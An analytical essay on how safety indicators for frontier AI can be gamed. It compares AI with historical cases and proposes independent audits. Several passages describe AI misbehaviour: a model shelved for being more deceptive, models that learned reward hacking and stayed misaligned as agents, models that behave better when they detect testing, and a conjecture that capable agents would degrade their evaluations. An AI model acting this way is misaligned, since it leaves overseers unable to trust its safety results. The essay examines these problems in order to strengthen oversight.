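An audit would be much less useful if it only checked that a company had followed its own framework, because a company with an undemanding framework would pass easily. California's law already gives large developers a reason to promise less or write vaguely, because the state can fine them for breaking their published frameworks. Anthropic deals with its legal duties partly in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

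### Decisions that cost something

A better test of whether safety indicators constrain a company is what it does when a bad result would cost it money. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

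This is good evidence that an internal test affected a major commercial decision. OpenAI lost a product launch in a close race, and it could have released the model with a less candid system card. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Outsiders cannot tell from that release how much of the improvement came from safer behaviour in general and how much from training aimed at the failed tests. Anthropic's experiments with blackmail scenarios showed how much the two can differ.

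Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He presented this and other measures as voluntary steps towards the legislation he proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

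It is less clear that an indicator caused this delay. The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic declared that it had crossed its research threshold, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay may also have little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The estimate depends on the forecasters' model, but it shows why the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much it improves safety.

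The people who prepare a company's safety reports may also know things that the reports leave out. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The shelved model, reported days earlier, supports the second claim. Robinson was unusually well placed to judge how the company treated the work behind its published results, though his criticism does not show that any of them were false.

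## What the cases share and what they predict for AI developers

When an employee resigns over how a company handles safety, outsiders may learn something that the published results left out. Campbell proposed studying how people had uncovered corrupted indicators, so that institutions could build in whatever had worked instead of leaving such discoveries to chance. Six older institutions and three kinds of AI indicator now offer material for such a study.

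The first table compares how organisations produced and used each number.

| Case | What the number decided | Who recorded it | Room for discretion | Independent second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet plans | Managers' bonuses and careers | The managers | Wide | Partly: buyers, who had their own plans to meet |
| School tests | Rewards and penalties for schools, teachers or pupils | Testing authorities, though teachers often handled answer sheets | Little over scoring, much over teaching | Yes: tests without consequences |
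| Crime statistics | Police commanders' reputations | The police | Wide, except for homicide | Victim surveys, but rarely for local forces |
| NHS waiting times | Star ratings and chief executives' jobs | Hospital and ambulance trusts | Moderate | Partly: patient surveys and death records |
| Car emissions | Approval for sale, taxes and penalties | In Europe, laboratories that makers paid | Wide over how makers prepared the car | Yes: road tests and fuel records |
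| Injury rates | Bonuses and inspectors' priorities | The company | Moderate: workers could leave incidents unreported | None for the risk of disaster |
| AI leaderboards | Publicity and company valuations | Outside operators or developers | Wide over which variant to enter | Partly: new or altered questions |
| AI safety tests | Reputations and some releases | Usually the developer | Wide over tests, settings and publication | Few: private tests and a covert federal one |
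| AI company grades and thresholds | Reputations and required safeguards | Graders using company documents; companies for thresholds | Wide over definitions | Little: partial outside reviews |

The second table compares what happened.

| Case | Main form of gaming | How it came to light | Did the real outcome improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet plans | Distorted output and false reports | Investigators, emigrants and the Soviet press | Output grew, but quality lagged |
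| School tests | Coaching for the test | Comparison with a second test | Sometimes, more often in maths |
| Crime statistics | Reclassifying or not recording crimes | Whistleblowers and inspectors | Homicide fell in Washington; other trends are less certain |
| NHS waiting times | Threshold effects and altered times | Inspectors' charts and spot checks | Waits fell, and probably deaths in A&E; some unmeasured care got worse |
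| Car emissions | Designing and preparing cars for the test | Outsiders' road tests | Yes, but much less than the ratings |
| Injury rates | Attention to minor injuries over major hazards | Inquiries after disasters | Not for major hazards at Texas City |
| AI leaderboards | Choosing among variants; training on similar questions | Outside researchers, many of them at a rival | Yes, by an unknown amount |
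| AI safety tests | Training on cases like the test | The developer's own wider audits | Partly, but outsiders can rarely tell |
| AI company grades and thresholds | None proved; companies loosened some thresholds | Published revisions and outside reviews | Unknown |

Who kept the record seems to have affected how people gamed a measure more than whether they did. Soviet managers, police officers and ambulance staff recorded the figures that others used to judge them, so they could alter them. Most teachers and car makers had less control over the final score, and they changed their teaching or the test car instead. The Atlanta teachers who corrected answer sheets were an exception, but they had physical access to the sheets. An AI developer that runs its own safety tests could alter the results or adjust the model to suit the tests.

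In some cases, performance also improved while it was being measured. English ambulances got faster, Texas pupils learned more maths, and AI models became more capable. In most of the cases, though, researchers could tell how much of an improvement was real only if somebody had collected a second measure.

### Five predictions

In late 2026, anyone drawing predictions from the older cases already knows much of what AI developers have done. A match with past events is therefore weaker evidence for a prediction than a match with future results, and each prediction should specify a result that would count against it.

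**Developers will shift effort to the tests that people watch.** This prediction would be wrong if models improved as fast on neglected safety problems as on those in well-known benchmarks. Models pass more than 90% of items on several established tests of whether they refuse harmful requests, but do much worse on some newer kinds of test. *SSP-Bench* (2026) measured whether models would leak personal information when an attacker disguised the request as a routine job, such as summarising or redacting a text. No model gave a safe response more than 53.9% of the time. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested whether models take account of who is asking, and the best score was 63.8%.

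These low scores fit the prediction, but the new tests may just be harder. Comparing scores on an obscure test before and after it joined a popular leaderboard would give stronger evidence. Cars improved quickly on the passenger side once crash ratings covered it, and a similar jump in AI scores would suggest that developers had been neglecting what the test measures.

In an Anthropic study that Hochberg cites, researchers had models learn to cheat in real coding environments, and the models went on to misbehave in other ways. After standard safety training, the models behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but remained misaligned when they worked as agents. A developer that published only the chat results would have reported that the safety training had worked.

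**Developers will loosen definitions before they falsify results.** Loosening a definition is usually legal, and a developer can often give a respectable reason for it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues that when a company's regulatory duties increase with its assessed risk, it has a reason to reduce its formal exposure instead of the harm it does. The prediction would fail if a developer were found to have invented safety results without changing its definitions, or if revisions tightened safety frameworks as often as they loosened them.

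The best evidence on revisions is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which examined every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks. It traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of material changes, a reader of the developer's own account of the revision would not learn what had changed and in which direction. The figure was 70% for changes that weakened a commitment and 52% for changes that strengthened one.

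An AI model did the first round of coding. Zhu, who designed the coding scheme, individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no one else coded the data independently. Zhu's corrections mostly made the developers look more open, so they don't suggest a bias towards the finding. Counting changes also gives a trivial weakening the same weight as a serious one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found unexplained weakenings at xAI and Google DeepMind, but adds that a company might strengthen its internal practice while simplifying the public document.

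Anthropic, for example, changed the definition of its safety levels before it would have broken a promise about them. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company treated a new model as third-level although its current policy did not publicly define the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

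No public evidence shows that a leading developer has forged a safety score. That fits the prediction, but outsiders would find a forged score much harder to detect than a revised document.

**Results will cluster just below thresholds.** Safety frameworks rely heavily on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", which take effect when a model reaches a threshold, so a developer has a reason to find that its model is just below one. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". One indicator of Anthropic's research speed-up was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2, but a single estimate can't show clustering, and the company later declared that it had crossed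 the threshold.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, allows a better test. The EU places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If developers were avoiding this threshold, few models would cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to cross it within months. Larger training runs usually make better products, so a leading developer probably loses more by staying below the threshold than by complying with the extra duties.

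Some smaller developers may still keep their training compute just below the threshold. A chart of training compute could show this, much as inspectors' charts of ambulance response times showed a drop after eight minutes. But the developers supply the figures, and a European Commission research report, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses how difficult it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs. For now, this prediction has the least support of the five.

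**Scores on published tests will rise faster than scores on held-back tests.** This prediction would be wrong if the two rose together over several generations of models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrails, which are separate models that screen requests for danger, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the guardrail with the best overall accuracy, was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones.

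Memorised prompts could explain such a gap, but so could difficulty, because the public prompts were openly harmful while the new ones hid the harm behind professional language. The study also compares scores at a single point in time, whereas the prediction is about change over time. Regularly writing new tests to the same specifications would provide better evidence. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) does this for general capabilities, building private questions from the latest six months of scientific papers in eight fields. A safety version would resemble the national tests that exposed inflated state scores in American schools.

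**Supervisors who need good results will avoid checking them closely.** Soviet party secretaries ignored false reports that made their regions look successful, and British ministers did not have waiting-time figures systematically audited. In AI, the groups with similar motives include company boards, governments that want domestic developers to win, and testing businesses that sell services to those they rank. This prediction would be wrong if these groups regularly commissioned tough checks and published unwelcome results.

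There is little evidence for or against this prediction. GAO published an embarrassing result from its covert test, but an audit office gains nothing from a developer's success. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model and Anthropic's announcement about its research threshold are better evidence against the prediction, because both companies' leaders acted on bad news even though this put their companies at some disadvantage. However, outsiders would not know about bad news that leaders had successfully ignored.

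### Famous cases and quiet ones

People remember an indicator when its gaming causes a scandal, so the well-known cases exaggerate how often gaming occurs. Suppose there are 1,000 indicators and organisations seriously game 100 of them. If half of the gamed indicators become famous but only 1% of the others do, there will be 59 famous indicators, and 50 of them, or 85%, will be gamed. Someone who studied only famous cases would think that serious gaming was the rule, although it affected one indicator in ten. (These numbers are invented.)

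Campbell thought the census and the cost-of-living index were relatively immune to gaming. The census is weak evidence that an indicator can resist gaming, because few decisions had depended on it. The cost-of-living index is better evidence because governments did use it. Campbell did not explain why it had stayed reliable, but he urged others to study how the institutions behind it worked. One likely reason is that a statistical agency collected the prices, and nobody judged the agency by whether prices rose or fell.

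Studies of whole systems are less vulnerable to this objection than scandals are, and they generally found less dramatic gaming. State test scores in the United States have outpaced national ones only modestly in recent years, and English police correctly classified nearly all the crimes they recorded, although they failed to record many others. Researchers found signs of serious cheating in only a small minority of Chicago classrooms. The false improvement in European fuel ratings was an exception because it was large and common to every major carmaker.

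The older cases are therefore a better guide to which way gaming shifts scores than to how much. They justify checking whether a developer's published scores have improved more than its real safety, but not subtracting a standard amount from every score.

### Where AI developers differ

In some respects, the older cases seem too optimistic a guide to AI safety indicators. A teacher prepares pupils for an exam that somebody else wrote, but AI developers write many of their own safety tests and decide which results to publish. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test, even if its developer wants an accurate result.

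The consequences of a mistake about AI safety could also be harder to reverse. Volkswagen could buy back its cars, and a school district can change its test. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, points out that many industries accepted strict outside checks only after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. If the first clear sign that AI safety scores were wrong was a catastrophe, society might not be able to correct them afterwards.

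Other differences make gaming easier to catch in AI models. A tester can run fresh copies of the same model thousands of times, changing one detail of the task each time, whereas pupils remember a test they have taken. If a model fails 1% of the time, 10,000 independent runs will typically measure that rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. The tester can also compare results on a published test and a held-back one on the same day, which Koretz's team could do for pupils only after long negotiations with a school district.

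This advantage depends on testing the right model. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have changed models during an evaluation and, when their computers were overloaded, substituted weaker versions without telling the testers. More runs also don't help if the model detects that every run is a test.

There are also few frontier developers, so an inspector could examine all of them closely, which would be impossible with every classroom in Chicago. But some statistical methods need large numbers. Inspectors found altered ambulance times because each service had answered thousands of calls, while a handful of companies will produce too few danger ratings to form a smooth curve.

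Employees and rivals provide another check. Researchers at Cohere helped expose how larger companies used Chatbot Arena, and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly criticised those companies. Rivals are less useful when they all benefit from the same weakness. European car makers had engineers who could have measured one another's emissions, but it was mostly outside researchers who exposed the problem.

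### Gaming a test and degrading it

A regulator can counter some gaming by improving the test, but this works less well if the organisation being tested can also weaken the test. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, distinguishes these two situations for AI agents. The paper proves results about agents that game a test they cannot weaken, but offers only conjectures about agents that can also weaken it.

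The part Wang and Huang prove assumes a fixed evaluation that covers only some of the qualities that matter, and an agent that divides limited effort among all of them. Let w be the true value of a quality, r the weight the evaluation gives it, and λ the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent, between 0 and 1. The agent acts as if a measured quality were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. They prove that if every quality gets some effort, the unmeasured ones get less than they would under the best division of effort.

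For example, suppose two qualities are equally valuable but only one is measured, with w and r equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.5. The agent then treats the measured quality as worth 1 and the unmeasured one as worth 0.5. If the benefit from each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent will put 80 out of 100 hours into the measured quality and 20 into the other, when the best division is 50 each.

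They also prove that tests cover a shrinking share of what matters as agents get more tools, unless spending on tests grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. This is because each pair of tools can interact in a new way. If every tool and every pair adds one quality to check, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 20 tools create 210. If a developer doubled its tests from 30 to 60 as its agent went from 10 tools to 20, coverage would fall from 55% to 29%.

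These results apply only partly to companies. The model fixes the total amount of effort, so it leaves out cases where a target makes people work harder, as targets apparently did in Indian schools and English ambulance services. It also assumes that an agent indifferent to the evaluation would pursue the principal's real goals, but a company that nobody tested would be more likely to pursue profit.

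In the conjectured part, the agent can put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Wang and Huang suggest that a weak agent gains more from ordinary work, but above some level of capability, further work adds so little reward that the agent gains more by interfering with the evaluation. Near that level, a more capable agent could leave its principal worse off. To get this result, they assume that evaluations cover less as agents become more capable, which they call plausible but not undeniable. They also have not shown in general that the advantage of interfering keeps growing with capability, which a full proof would need.

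Human organisations already do both. A developer that trains a model on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test is working within a fixed evaluation. A police department that disbands its review unit weakens the evaluation itself, whatever its motive, as does a developer that gives outside testers days instead of weeks. These examples show why a regulator should protect the testing process as well as improve the questions, but they don't confirm the conjecture, which concerns AI agents above a certain level of capability.

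### What the cases suggest about safeguards

Having a separate person or office keep the records is effective against false records. English police forces recorded far more of the crimes reported to them when a central office took the calls. This does not prevent coaching, because a coached pupil's score accurately records their answers. Similarly, if outsiders ran a published AI benchmark, the developer could not choose favourable settings but could still train on similar questions.

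Outside evaluators have often found what insiders missed or kept quiet. An outside evaluator exposed the Texarkana contractors, and Campbell notes that the Seattle teachers' union acted as the watchdog in a later experiment with the same kind of contract. The union had a reason to look closely because contractors were taking over teaching. A watchdog with its own interests can be useful if others can check its evidence, as Arena did with the study by Cohere's researchers.

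Unannounced and held-back tests have the best record of finding large gaps between published and actual performance, as they did with Volkswagen's emissions and the inflated scores in Koretz's school district. If testers replaced held-back questions regularly, they could also publish each old set for outsiders to check.

It is less clear that using several measures helps. Campbell hoped it would, but he acknowledged that V. F. Ridgway had doubted it in a 1956 article on performance measures. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, Ridgway found problems with every arrangement:

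- With one measure, people neglected everything else. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked quick ones as the deadline approached and left urgent ones waiting.
- With several separate measures, people had to judge for themselves whether a gain on one was worth a loss on another.
- With a single score that combined several measures, the weights settled that question, but a US Air Force system of this kind caused tension, hostility between crews and distorted communication.

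Evidence from AI safety benchmarks partly supports both men. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 open models on the prompts from five benchmarks and scored each set of responses with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. The scoring method affected results more than the prompts did, and the choice of benchmark substantially changed the order of the models in the middle of the ranking. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy or hate. A second benchmark therefore adds information, as Campbell hoped. But the 25 combinations of prompts and scoring methods also let a developer choose which of 25 results to report. Using several measures is more likely to help if someone other than the developer decides which to publish and readers can see each one separately.

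Campbell also suggested lowering the stakes. He wanted researchers to evaluate policies and refuse to evaluate individual administrators, partly because people whose careers were at risk could sabotage the research. GAO's anonymous results also lowered the stakes. But public shaming seems to have driven much of the improvement in English ambulance services, so a regulator that removes this pressure to reduce gaming may also lose real improvements.

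### Independent audits and who pays for them

Brundage and colleagues propose combining several of these safeguards in regular audits of frontier developers. An auditor would use confidential information to verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The audit would cover the whole company, because a finding about one model can be correct and still mislead people about the company's overall risk. BP's injury rate at Texas City misled executives in much the same way.

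They describe four levels of audit, with rough costs that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What it could detect | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Some honest errors | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Selective reporting of good results; sloppy safety practices | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs |
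| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced. An auditor at the first level trusts much of what the company says, so the second is the lowest level at which an auditor would catch the forms of gaming most common in the older cases. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

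The proposal includes protections against gaming. Auditors would choose their own measures and could write down their criteria before seeing results. Companies would promise not to keep test questions or train on them without permission. Auditors could also plant marked data among the questions to detect later whether a model had trained on them. At the second level, auditors would check that the model they tested was the one customers used. This check would have caught Meta's special entry on Chatbot Arena.

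The main risk is that auditors will come to depend on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, payment not to depend on the findings, and people to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Even with these safeguards, an auditor may be lenient with a client to win the next contract.

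The small number of frontier AI developers makes it harder for auditors to avoid depending on any one client. In finance, concern about an auditor's independence typically starts when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and the AI Safety Index grades only nine companies. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors will need other kinds of work.

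The proposal also discusses having insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy pay for audits, but does not choose between them. Insurers would want accurate audits because they would pay for mistakes. There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. Several of the proposal's contributors work at organisations that already test models for developers, which gives them first-hand knowledge of the problem but also a stake in how it is solved.

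Whoever pays them, auditors would still need a legal right of access to the developer's models, records and staff. Without it, they would depend on the developer's goodwill, as outside testers do now.
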